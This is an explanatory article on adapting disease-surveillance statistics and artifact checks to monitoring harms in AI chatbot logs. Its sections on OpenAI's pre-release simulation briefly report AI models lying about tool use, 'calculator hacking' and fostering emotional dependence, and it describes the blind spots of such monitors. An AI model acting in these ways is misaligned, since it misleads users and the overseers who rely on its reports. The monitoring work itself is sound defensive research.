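μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts during the baseline period. Suppose the alarm threshold is 3 and counts rise by two standard deviations and stay there. With ω at 0.4, T_t passes the threshold on the third day. With ω at 0.9, it never does, because the method has almost no memory. A one-day spike of 3.5 standard deviations has the opposite result: the version with ω at 0.9 catches it and the version with 0.4 does not.

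The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far counts have exceeded expectations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

S_t is the running total, and z_t is how many standard deviations the latest count lies above the expected value. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops tiny excesses from adding up. If k is 0.5 and counts stay one standard deviation above normal, the total grows by 0.5 a week and passes a threshold of 4 in the ninth week. A method that requires an excess of three standard deviations in a single week will probably not raise an alarm.

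CUSUM also adds up errors in the baseline. If usage grows by 1% a week and the expected value stays the same, the running total will eventually trigger an alarm because of that growth alone. Analysts therefore usually predict each count with a regression first and apply CUSUM only to the part the regression cannot explain. Salmon and colleagues describe a version that measures how much better a raised level, such as double the normal one, explains the recent counts than the normal level does. The analyst has to either choose in advance what size of rise to look for or let the software estimate it, which takes more computing.

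### Learning what a normal year looks like

A regression can learn that flu comes every winter or that Mondays are busy. Public health institutes across Europe use one called the Farrington algorithm for weekly reports of infections. To judge a week in March, the original version looks at the weeks around the same date in earlier years. With five years of data and three weeks on either side, that makes 35 counts. It fits them to

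log μ_t = α + βt

where μ_t is the expected count in week t, α sets the general level and β is the trend. Because the equation uses a logarithm, effects multiply: a β of 0.01 means growth of about 1% a week. The algorithm also estimates how widely the counts scatter. If cases occurred independently, the variance (the standard deviation squared) would equal the mean. Real cases come in bunches, so the algorithm sets the variance to φμ_t, where φ is 1 or more, and a larger φ gives a higher threshold.

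Past outbreaks could distort the baseline, as they do with C1, so the algorithm gives unusually high weeks less weight. The original version did this even to weeks whose counts were within normal variation, so it underestimated that variation and set the threshold too low.

*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) set out to reduce the false reports without losing the power to detect outbreaks. The result is known as Farrington Flexible. It uses all the weeks of the year instead of a few, with an extra term for the season:

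log μ_t = α + βt + δ_{j(t)}

The year has ten parts, j(t) is the part that week t falls in, and δ is the adjustment for that part. The new version reduces the weight of past weeks only when they are far out of line. It also leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline, so that an outbreak that is just beginning cannot raise its own threshold. It then calculates an exceedance score:

X = (y₀ − μ₀) / (U − μ₀)

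where y₀ is the current count, μ₀ the expected count and U the threshold. A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested the algorithms on reports of 959 diseases and found that the original typically produced about twice as many false positives as its successors.

England's daily syndromic data needed something else, because family doctors close at weekends while telephone lines get busier. The English team built a regression called RAMMIE, which stands for "rising activity, multilevel mixed effects, indicator emphasis":

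log μ_t = log N_t + β_{day} + α_{month} + γH_t

N_t is the denominator, β and α adjust for the day of the week and the month, and γ adjusts for public holidays, with H_t equal to 1 on a holiday and 0 otherwise. The expected count is the denominator multiplied by a factor for the day, a factor for the month and, on public holidays, a factor for the holiday. In *Beyond aberration detection* (Morbey, 2016), the team refits the models every eight weeks and uses the total number of consultations as the denominator. If a group of surgeries fails to send its data one morning, that total falls, and so does the expected count.

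RAMMIE had no term for long-term trends, so it raised many false alarms when a syndrome was slowly becoming more common. An AI company whose users keep changing what they ask for would need a trend term.

### Searching for a rise in one place

A rise in one neighbourhood can go unnoticed in a city's total. Testing each neighbourhood separately would produce many false alarms by chance, and nobody knows in advance how large an area an outbreak will cover. The scan statistic that Kulldorff and colleagues designed for New York checks many overlapping areas and periods and corrects for the number it checks.

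The method draws circles on the map, from a single postcode up to a radius of 5 km, and combines each with the last one to seven days. For each postcode and day it calculates an expected count:

μ_zd = (C_z × C_d) / C

C_z is the number of cases in postcode z over the whole 30 days of data, C_d is the number in the city on day d, and C is the total. If a postcode normally has 5% of the city's cases and the city has 200 cases today, the postcode should have 10. The expected count for a circle, μ_A, is the sum over its postcodes and days. The method then scores each circle by a likelihood ratio:

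(c_A / μ_A)^{c_A} × ((C − c_A) / (C − μ_A))^{C − c_A}

where c_A is the actual number of cases in the circle. The score is high when the circle has many more cases than expected and everywhere else has slightly fewer.

To test whether the best score could be due to chance, the software shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times and finds the best score in each shuffled set. If the real score is higher than all 999, a score that high would occur by chance about once in a thousand days.

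In data from 9 February 2002, the scan picked out 17 postcodes in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, where 63 people had gone to hospital with diarrhoea over two days, compared with an expected 35. A sharp citywide rise in diarrhoea followed immediately. But the scan can detect a rise only if it is larger in some postcodes than in others. If cases double in every postcode at once, the expected counts double too, and no group of postcodes stands out.

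This scan also misses small clusters. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* reports a test in which New York's health department added 120 small artificial clusters to real data, averaging two extra cases per postcode per day. With thresholds set so that 5% of ordinary results were false alarms, the scan found none of the clusters, and the best of the four methods that searched by place found 3%.

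If an AI company used countries, languages or model versions instead of postcodes, the scan would not flag growth in usage as long as every group grew at the same rate. But it would also miss a faulty update that reached everyone at once, unless an older version was still running for comparison.

### How many outbreaks the methods find

Seattle's health department ran an unusually thorough comparison of outbreak-detection algorithms, *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007). It used real daily counts from nine emergency departments for four syndromes, which averaged 60, 35, 10 and 2 visits a day. The researchers simulated 310 outbreaks of 5 to 50 extra cases, lasting 1 to 32 days. Some began with a surge, like an anthrax release, and others built up slowly, like measles. The researchers added each outbreak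 to each syndrome's counts on 183 different starting dates, which made 226,920 test series.

A method that raises more alarms will catch more outbreaks, so the researchers set each method's threshold to give one alert per hundred days on the original data.

| Method | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| C1 | 34% |
| C3 | 36% |
| C2 | 39% |
| EWMA, ω = 0.4 | 41% |
| EWMA, ω = 0.9 | 45% |
| Regression with weekday, month, holiday and trend | 54% |

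The regression performed best for every size, length and shape of outbreak. This surprised the researchers, who had expected different methods to suit different outbreaks. All four syndromes varied with the day of the week, and only the regression accounted for that.

Even the regression missed nearly half of the outbreaks. It found 85% when the syndrome averaged two visits a day, but only 28% when it averaged 60. It raised an alarm 84% of the time when flu-like illness doubled from 35 cases to 70 on a single day, but less than half the time when 20 extra cases arrived in a day. Jackson and colleagues point out that a doctor, or anyone looking at a graph, would probably notice the larger surges anyway.

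The long outbreaks also make the methods look better than they are. A method that raised an alarm at random on one day in a hundred would count as detecting more than a quarter of the 32-day outbreaks.

The English comparison used only artificial data. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, created 16 kinds of daily series to represent the more than 12,000 that the English team analyses. They generated 100 seven-year versions of each kind and added an outbreak lasting about three weeks to the final year, in four sizes. They ran RAMMIE, with a trend term added, on daily counts, and adapted Farrington Flexible and EARS, which they describe as mainly weekly methods, by giving them running seven-day totals.

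| Method | Days outside the added outbreaks that triggered an alarm |
|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 1.9% |
| EARS-NB, a regression version of EARS | 3.1% |
| RAMMIE | 4.7% |
| C1 | 7.8% |
| C2 | 16.6% |
| C3 | 18.8% |

RAMMIE was the most likely to raise at least one alarm during an outbreak and typically did so two or three days before Farrington Flexible and EARS-NB. Farrington Flexible missed more outbreaks, especially small ones, but once it had detected one, it raised alarms on more of the remaining days. Noufaily and colleagues attribute much of this to the seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise at first but still include it days later.

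Unlike Seattle's, this comparison did not equalise the methods' alarm rates, so RAMMIE's lead came with about two and a half times as many false alarms as Farrington Flexible produced. Some of those may have been correct detections of the simulated flu season, which the researchers did not count as an outbreak. The methods ranked much the same whatever the size of the outbreak or the kind of series, so the researchers advise choosing a method by what matters most to its users, such as speed or few false alarms.

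The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) found that CUSUM did significantly better than C1, C2 and C3 when applied to the errors of a regression. New York's health department did much the same in its 2017 study, but CUSUM came last of six methods, detecting under 2% of 300 citywide outbreaks. A version of C2 with two of the repairs described above detected 13%. The best method, a relative of the EWMA that also follows trends and seasons, detected 19%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper's own breakdown shows the best method detecting at least 27% of every kind of outbreak, which doesn't fit with 19% overall. But CUSUM does poorly in the breakdown too. The repairs to C2 may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. CUSUM is also sensitive to its settings, and in New York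 it signaled often with a 12-week baseline and rarely with a four-week one.

For an AI company, the Seattle results are a further reason to count narrow categories, though each additional category brings more false alarms.

### What chatbot logs need first

These methods only work if each category means the same thing every week, so a company needs fixed classifiers or topics rather than clusters that change from run to run. It also needs to record total usage, preferably by topic, country and model version.

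The hardest requirement to meet is a baseline that stays valid when a company releases a new model. A health department can build a baseline from five winters because people fall ill in much the same way each year. A new model may behave differently from the previous one as soon as it is released, and companies release new models often. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1 Thinking run from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and its data for GPT-5.2 begin two days later. Those 28 days would be just enough for the longest baseline that Tokars and colleagues tested. Farrington Flexible excludes the most recent 26 weeks, so it would have had no GPT-5.1 Thinking data to use as a baseline.

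Keeping the old model's baseline is risky too. OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that 11 of them rose or fell in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. C1 could start again after a week of data from the new model, but its baseline would then include any harm that arrived with the release.

### Forecasting the baseline before a release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method that could help. It replays old conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave.

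The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks these replies for each of the 20 behaviours, which range from hateful content to lying about tool use. The company also runs a separate search for kinds of misbehaviour not on the list. After the release, it applies the same checks to real conversations and compares the results with its forecast.

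The conversations stay the same and only the model changes, so a shift in what people talk about cannot explain a difference between the old replies and the new ones. With ordinary logs, a company has to work out afterwards how much of a difference came from the model and how much from what people were talking about.

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind. OpenAI also tested the method retrospectively on earlier models.

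Across these models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. OpenAI puts the worst errors at roughly tenfold, but *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports a 21-fold error for GPT-5.4, whose calculator hacking was far more common than forecast. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. When they removed that source of error, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

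OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. More than a third of samples that size would miss a behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate, so companies need other tests for rare but catastrophic failures.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tried a forecast that needed far less computing, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. This forecast came closer than the simulation for 9 of the 20 behaviours, and the simulation was no more accurate overall. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on whatever changed most, but those are also the behaviours for which a company most needs a new baseline.

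Both forecasts missed some changes. Replies that encouraged emotional dependence occurred 32 times in 100,000 with GPT-5.4, but the previous model's rate was about 13 and the simulation predicted 11. The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a harm that develops over many replies, though OpenAI saw no clear improvement when it tried simulating more of them. Old conversations also can't show how people will use a feature added later.

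A company without enough private logs could replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Most forecasts were still informative, but errors were far larger for behaviours that depend on tools or long tasks, which those chats rarely involved.

OpenAI uses Deployment Simulation to judge risks before a release, and has not described using it to set alarm thresholds afterwards. A company that did so would have to allow for errors in the forecast as well as for chance. Suppose it forecasts 10 cases per 100,000 replies and checks 700,000 replies in the first week. It should expect 70 cases, and chance alone would rarely take the count above 95. But if the forecast is too low by the usual factor of 1.5, the true figure could be 105, and the forecasting error would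 set off an alarm set at 95.

A threshold well above 105 would avoid that, but would catch only large changes. The company could lower it as data on the new model accumulated, provided someone had first checked that the early weeks were acceptable. It would then have to keep updating the baseline. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical behaviour changed more while a model was in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

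## Rises that are not harms

An alarm means only that a count is higher than expected. The harm may have become more common, or the data may have changed for another reason. A reporting artifact is a change in the data caused by how people produce or record it, not by a change in the harm.

Dividing by total usage helps when a chatbot has simply gained users, but not when people start reporting things they used to keep to themselves, staff or software record the same thing differently, hospitals or users join or leave the data, or reports arrive late. Health departments have dealt with all of these problems, and one English case shows how convincing a false rise can be.

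### The boil-water notice in Lancashire

Between 31 July and 4 August 2015, routine tests at a water treatment works in North West England found *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea. The first results were 0.031 and 0.119 parasites per ten litres, below the level of 0.2 at which a company has to take steps such as flushing the pipes or closing the plant. But on 6 August the water company, United Utilities, told about 300,000 households in Lancashire and Blackpool to boil their drinking water. It began lifting the notice on 27 August, one area at a time, and finished on 6 September.

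Local and national media covered the story heavily, and residents were told to see a doctor if they had symptoms such as diarrhoea. *The potential impact of media reporting in syndromic surveillance* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) reports that England's surveillance team saw alarms for diarrhoea and gastroenteritis begin the same day, in calls to NHS 111 (the national health advice line) and in visits to out-of-hours doctors. Visits to ordinary family doctors peaked a few days later, after the weekend.

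| Measure | 2 July to 1 August | 6 August to 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visits to family doctors for gastroenteritis, per 100,000 people | 13.49 | 16.84 |
| Daily visits to family doctors for diarrhoea, per 100,000 people | 8.33 | 10.71 |
| Share of NHS 111 calls about diarrhoea, Blackpool | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Share of NHS 111 calls about diarrhoea, Lancashire | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Visits to family doctors rose by 24.8% for gastroenteritis and 28.5% for diarrhoea, and the pattern looked like an outbreak from contaminated water. Two neighbouring areas not covered by the notice showed no significant change. Diarrhoea increased but vomiting did not, which fits *Cryptosporidium*. People usually fall ill 2 to 12 days after swallowing the parasite, so the timing was plausible.

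But the local investigation could not link any confirmed infection to the water. Laboratories ran 264 tests a week in mid-August, up from about 155, and the extra tests seem to have been mostly negative. Laboratories later found more infections in the affected area, going from one a week to seven and then 12. By then the infection was becoming more common across England, and investigators either had too little information to link patients to the water or found other possible causes, such as travel.

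This evidence doesn't rule out a few infections from the water, but the extra positive tests came nearly three weeks after the first alarms, so they can't explain those alarms. Elliot and colleagues think it highly likely that the news led people who would otherwise have stayed at home to see a doctor. Doctors who knew about the notice may also have been more willing to record a specific stomach infection. The court that fined the company in 2017 heard that press coverage probably caused the extra visits, according to BBC News' *United Utilities fined £300,000 for water bug contamination*.

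In May 2024, South West Water issued a boil-water notice around Brixham, in Devon, and hundreds of people reported that they were ill. This time there was a real outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* (Drinking Water Inspectorate, *South West Water fined a record £1.853 million for drinking water failures*, 2026). It would have been a serious mistake to assume from the Lancashire case that publicity alone explained the rise.

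### New codes, new hospitals and late reports

Colorado's emergency departments recorded 70.3 visits for traumatic brain injury per 100,000 residents in September 2015 and 29.3 in October. American hospitals had switched to a new set of diagnosis codes on 1 October, and CDC's proposed definition of brain injury under the new codes left out "unspecified injury of the head", which had accounted for more than 60% of the visits. When De Crescenzo, Gabella and Johnson (2021) put that code back into their analysis, the fall disappeared.

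The narrower definition may well have been better. In an earlier check at a large city hospital, only 20% of patients with the old "unspecified" code met the clinical definition of a brain injury. So a health department can make its figures impossible to compare with last month's by improving its measurements.

Counts can also rise because more hospitals start sending data. An American network for sharing emergency-department data covered roughly 13% of the country's emergency visits in 2008 and 2009 and more than 40% by early 2011, according to *Applying a New Model for Sharing Population Health Data*. Its raw count of flu patients could have tripled without any increase in illness. Using rates instead of counts would help only if patients at the new hospitals were similar to those at the old ones.

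The usual remedy is to compare only hospitals that reported throughout. *Heat-Related Emergency Department Visits During the Northwestern Heat Wave* did this to compare the early summers of 2019 and 2021. An English study, *The Impact of Heatwaves on Community Morbidity and Healthcare Usage*, used only the 18 emergency departments that sent data continuously from 2012 to 2014. This makes the comparison fairer but discards a lot of data.

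Late reports more often hide a rise than create one. Tokars, English and colleagues (2010) found in *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* that records from civilian emergency departments typically reached CDC four hours after the visit in 2008, while those from military and veterans' facilities took about two days. Anyone looking at the current day's total would have missed most of the patients from the military and veterans' facilities. But if a laboratory sends three weeks of results on one day and analysts count them by date of arrival, the backlog will look like a sudden rise.

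Analysts can avoid the false rise by counting cases by the date of the illness. The latest weeks will then look too low, because some reports are still on their way. Correcting for this is called nowcasting. Analysts keep a table with a row for each week of illness and a column for each week of delay, which *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* calls the reporting triangle because the recent rows are still partly empty. From the older, complete rows they learn what share of cases usually arrives within each delay. The simplest correction divides by that share:

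estimated total = cases reported so far / F(d)

F(d) is the share of cases that normally arrives within d weeks. In an example from *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, 90 of one week's 100 cases have arrived after one week, 95 after five weeks and all 100 after ten, so F(1) is 0.9. If 108 cases from another week have arrived after one week, the estimated total for that week is 108 / 0.9 = 120.

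Correcting for late reports can also produce a false rise. Suppose clinics get a faster reporting system, and 99 of 100 cases now arrive within a week instead of 90. An analyst who still divides by 0.9 will estimate 110 cases. Reporting in batches also makes daily figures erratic, which is why most analysts use weekly ones, according to *Nowcast-It*.

*The COVID-19 pandemic* (Elliot, Harcourt and colleagues, 2020) describes how several of these problems affected England's surveillance team at once in early 2020. News of the first cases pushed up the counts for symptoms mentioned in the media. The team knew from experience that publicity affected telephone advice lines more than some other services, so it gave more weight to data from those less affected services. Then health services introduced codes for COVID-19, and calls about coughs appeared to fall because staff were recording them under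 the new codes.

Percentages became misleading too. Respiratory infections made up a much larger share of emergency visits because other patients were staying away, but the number of respiratory patients had hardly changed. The share of visits for heart problems looked normal while the number fell by almost half, which worried the team far more. The team switched its emergency-department reports from percentages to counts.

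### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels from people's searches. It had tested 50 million common searches and kept the 45 that best matched the CDC's past figures for flu-like illness. The estimates came out one to two weeks before the CDC's figures.

According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated the amount of flu and put the peak three weeks late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

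The 2009 failure probably came from how Google chose the searches. It had so many candidates that some matched the flu figures only because they also rose in winter. Google's engineers removed searches about high-school basketball by hand, but they may have missed others like them. Such searches would not have tracked the first pandemic wave, which did not come in winter.

*Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, attributes the later overestimates to flu's prominence in the news and to searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* later added support for the effect of news, finding spikes in flu searches during the pandemic without matching rises in CDC's figures for flu-like illness.

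But the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and news coverage is unlikely to have raised searches for that long. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in 2011 that it was suggesting further searches to users, and in early 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have led more people to search for flu. Outsiders could not confirm this because Google never published the 45 searches used to make the estimates.

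An AI company is in much the same position. It watches what people type into its own product, and it keeps changing that product.

### Problems that the labelling model adds

A triage nurse writes down a patient's complaint, while in Anthropic Insights a model summarizes each conversation and labels each cluster, and it makes its own mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic published the guidance it had written for outside researchers about these mistakes.

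The worst results come from questions that require an answer for every conversation. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude to running. Claude will invent one even for someone who only wants book recommendations, perhaps deciding that the person dislikes running because readers like to sit still. Similarly, if researchers ask what went wrong in each of 1,000 conversations and 990 were fine, all 1,000 will still end up in clusters that describe a problem. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier pick out the troubling conversations first. It removed all the answers to one question from a research group's results because it strongly suspected that the question's bad wording had made the clusters misleading.

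Labels also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, partly by design. Claude's instructions for naming clusters include the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which is meant to keep bland titles from hiding real harms. Anthropic's examples of harmless conversations with alarming labels include ordinary legal guidance labeled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer labeled "overconfidence" because Claude gave it without hedging. A label also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical one is milder than the label suggests.

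Some conversations are also in the wrong cluster, about 3% in Anthropic's original tests. In a sample of 250,000, that would be 7,500 conversations, while a harm that occurred once in 1,000 conversations would produce only 250. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so one cluster may contain unrelated activities. Each conversation gets only one description, which is a problem for the roughly 10% that cover several topics. If a user asks for a recipe and later mentions self-harm, the conversation may count only as cooking.

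For these reasons Anthropic strongly advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

Trends can be safer to rely on than totals, but only if the method of measurement stays the same. If a model's counts are always too high by the same amount, the excess should cancel out when a company compares one month with the next. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* makes this argument for incident data, with the same condition. Clusters don't meet the condition, because they differ from run to run even on the same data. Fixed categories can meet it, but only while the company leaves the labelling model and its instructions unchanged.

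### When the product changes

The health cases suggest several ways a change at an AI company could create a false rise. These are inferences, not published findings.

Suppose a company counts flattering replies, and its labelling model flags 200 in every 100,000. If the company switches to a stricter model that flags 300, the chart shows a 50% rise, although the chatbot has not changed. As in Colorado, the remedy is to apply one definition to both periods. The company could run the new model on last month's conversations, and if it flags about 300 there too, the rise comes from the labelling. This requires keeping some old conversations. The company would also be wise not to replace the chatbot and the labelling model in the same week.

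A new feature can increase the number of flagged conversations without any increase in harm. Suppose a chatbot gains a memory and begins each conversation with notes from earlier ones. If a user once mentioned suicidal thoughts, the notes may cause a classifier to flag every later conversation, even a request for help with a spreadsheet. The count keeps rising although the user mentioned suicide only once. Other features can cause a real increase in harm. If a new button invites people to ask about their medical results, more people may receive bad medical advice, even if the chatbot is no worse than before.

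News can make people test a chatbot. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous diet, thousands of readers may type in the same question to see what happens. Some will get the same bad answer, but few will intend to follow it. Many near-identical questions in short conversations would suggest testing, if they began on the day of the article. As in Brixham, though, some of the people behind the rise may be at risk, so someone should read a sample of the conversations.

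The set of users in the logs can change too. When Anthropic sampled conversations from its coding tool for outside researchers, it included only conversations from consumers who had agreed to let the company train its models on their data. If a company changed the default for a setting like that, many users could enter or leave the logs at once. Health departments would compare only the sources present in both periods. This comparison is harder with Anthropic Insights because each study draws its own random sample and the tool doesn't follow individual users over time.

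People could create a rise on purpose. Anthropic considered whether someone might plant conversations to make a topic look more common in a research study. It judged this impractical, partly because the company reveals the sampling dates only afterwards. Continuous monitoring would lose that protection, although a large number of planted conversations would still have to be picked by random sampling.

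### What incident databases get wrong

Outsiders mostly have to rely on public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, which takes its cases largely from news reports. These collections can show very large false rises. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to search that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It found two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about a survey of harmful chatbot personas.

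The paper's own estimate, based on usage figures, is that such conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Over the same period, conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because they assume other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistics could correct such a database. They borrowed the idea of epidemic phases and defined six for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They chose self-driving cars as their test case because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The researchers could therefore compare news coverage with a count close to the true number of collisions.

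The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. The researchers used the usual pattern of delays to raise the counts for recent months, then assigned each month to a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. They did the same with California's collision reports.

The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

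κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The news was covering different events from the ones that companies had to report. Late reporting was not the main problem, since shifting one series against the other by up to six months in either direction never made the match statistically significant. In October 2023, for example, the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but average monthly incidents in the database rose slightly over the following half-year as press coverage surged.

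The researchers then read the reports and used what they knew about the industry. They set aside Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and looked for when companies entered or left California. They picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that signaled the company's expansion, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. The last two events mark the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the official data, a period the statistical method had missed.

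That is encouraging, but the test was not blind, because the researchers did the reading themselves and had the official data to compare it with. They also acknowledge that they mainly recovered the amount of driving, not how dangerous each mile was. In a stronger test, specialists who had never seen California's figures would read the news reports.

Abraham and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of publicity from a count of deepfake incidents, using the number of Google searches for "deepfake". After they also adjusted for the availability of deepfake software, the counts began rising in March 2022, while the raw counts rose sharply only in 2023. No official record exists to show which date is better. This kind of correction is risky because serious harm also attracts publicity, so subtracting everything that rises with the news could remove part of a real increase.

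### A checklist for a suspicious rise

These cases suggest the following checks, though no single one is enough. Lancashire's rise would still have looked real in a comparison with neighbouring areas, because the suspect water and the advice to see a doctor had reached the same people. A better comparison group would have been people who heard the same news and advice but drank different water. An artifact and a real harm can also happen together, so finding one is not a reason to stop looking for the other.

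| Check | Result that suggests an artifact |
|---|---|
| List what changed just before the rise: news coverage, the labelling model, its instructions, product features, privacy settings | The rise starts on the day of one of these changes |
| Run the current labelling model and question on older conversations | The older count goes up as well |
| See whether the question allows the answer "nothing notable" | It doesn't, and most of the problems are trivial |
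| Repeat the count with only the products, countries and types of account present in both periods | The rise disappears |
| Look at both the number of cases and their share of all conversations | Only the share has risen, because other conversations have fallen |
| Find a group that saw the same news but did not use the suspect model or feature | The rise is just as large in that group |
| Count by the date of the conversation, not the date of the complaint or report | The rise spreads out over earlier weeks |
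| Have authorised staff read a random sample of flagged conversations from before and after the rise | There are more flags, but no more confirmed cases |

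## Why most alarms are false

Most of a company's alarms can be false even after it rules out every reporting artifact. Serious harms are rare and harmless conversations are very common, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces more false flags than true ones.

### A good classifier and a rare harm

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 95% of the real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags would be correct.

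The share of flags that turn out to be real is the positive predictive value, or PPV. Bayes' theorem gives it for any test:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, the share of all conversations examined that contain the harm. The sensitivity, s, is the share of those conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. With p = 0.0001, s = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the result is 0.0094, which means that fewer than 1% of flagged conversations are real cases.

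The same classifier would be quite useful for a common harm:

| Base rate | True flags per million conversations | False flags per million conversations | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

Catching more of the real cases would hardly raise the PPV, which would still be only 1% if the classifier found all 100 of them. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the PPV to 8.7%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise the PPV to 49%. As a rough rule, half the flags are right only when the false-positive rate is as low as the base rate.

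False flags also inflate estimates of how common a harm is. In the example, the classifier flags about 1% of conversations, so a company that reported 1% as the rate of harm would overstate it a hundredfold.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the search for users in a mental health crisis to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for a disease that rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives because otherwise it would miss too many real cases.

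Few studies publish a PPV for AI models that look for serious problems. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which examines how severe language models' errors are, had two AI judges rate the models' answers and an expert rate 100 of those answers. At one cut-off for a severe error, the judges' PPV was 0.18. The published rates imply that the judges flagged 11 of the 100 answers and the expert agreed on two of them. The judges flagged every answer that the expert considered severe, but two cases are weak evidence of high sensitivity. They also flagged about 9% of the answers that the expert did not consider severe. If their error rates were the same for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, about one flag in 900 would be right.

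### Five thousand clusters a week

Alarms based on counts have the same problem. Suppose a company tracks 5,000 clusters and tests each one every week, with a threshold that chance alone crosses 1% of the time. It will get about 50 false alarms a week, or 200 a month. If one new harm appears that month and the test detects it, staff will have to find it among those 200. C1, which raises a false alarm about once in 65 tests, would produce about 77 a week.

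Real but harmless rises also trigger alarms. In exam season, dozens of clusters about homework may grow at once. Each alarm will be statistically correct, but nobody will need to act on any of them.

### What became of real alarms

England's syndromic surveillance team records what it decides about each alarm. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) analysed the 67,505 alarms from August 2013 to October 2015. The software checked more than 12,000 series a day and raised about 100 alarms, so fewer than 1% of the series set one off on a typical day. After staff assessed the alarms, 62 (about one in 1,000) led to an alert, or roughly one alert a fortnight, and 380 (about six in 1,000) led to further monitoring.

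Some of the other alarms were presumably real rises that the team already knew about or didn't consider important. Lake and colleagues point out that the decisions may also be wrong, because usually nobody can establish afterwards which alarms deserved an alert. Staff entered a decision for only 592 alarms, and the researchers counted the blanks as "no action". The team's earlier figure was 122 alerts from 4,118 alarms, or 3%. That is about thirty times as high, so the result probably depends a great deal on which alarms a study includes.

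Accuracy is a poor measure of a system that looks for rare events. In this record, a program that dismissed every alarm would have agreed with the team 99.3% of the time.

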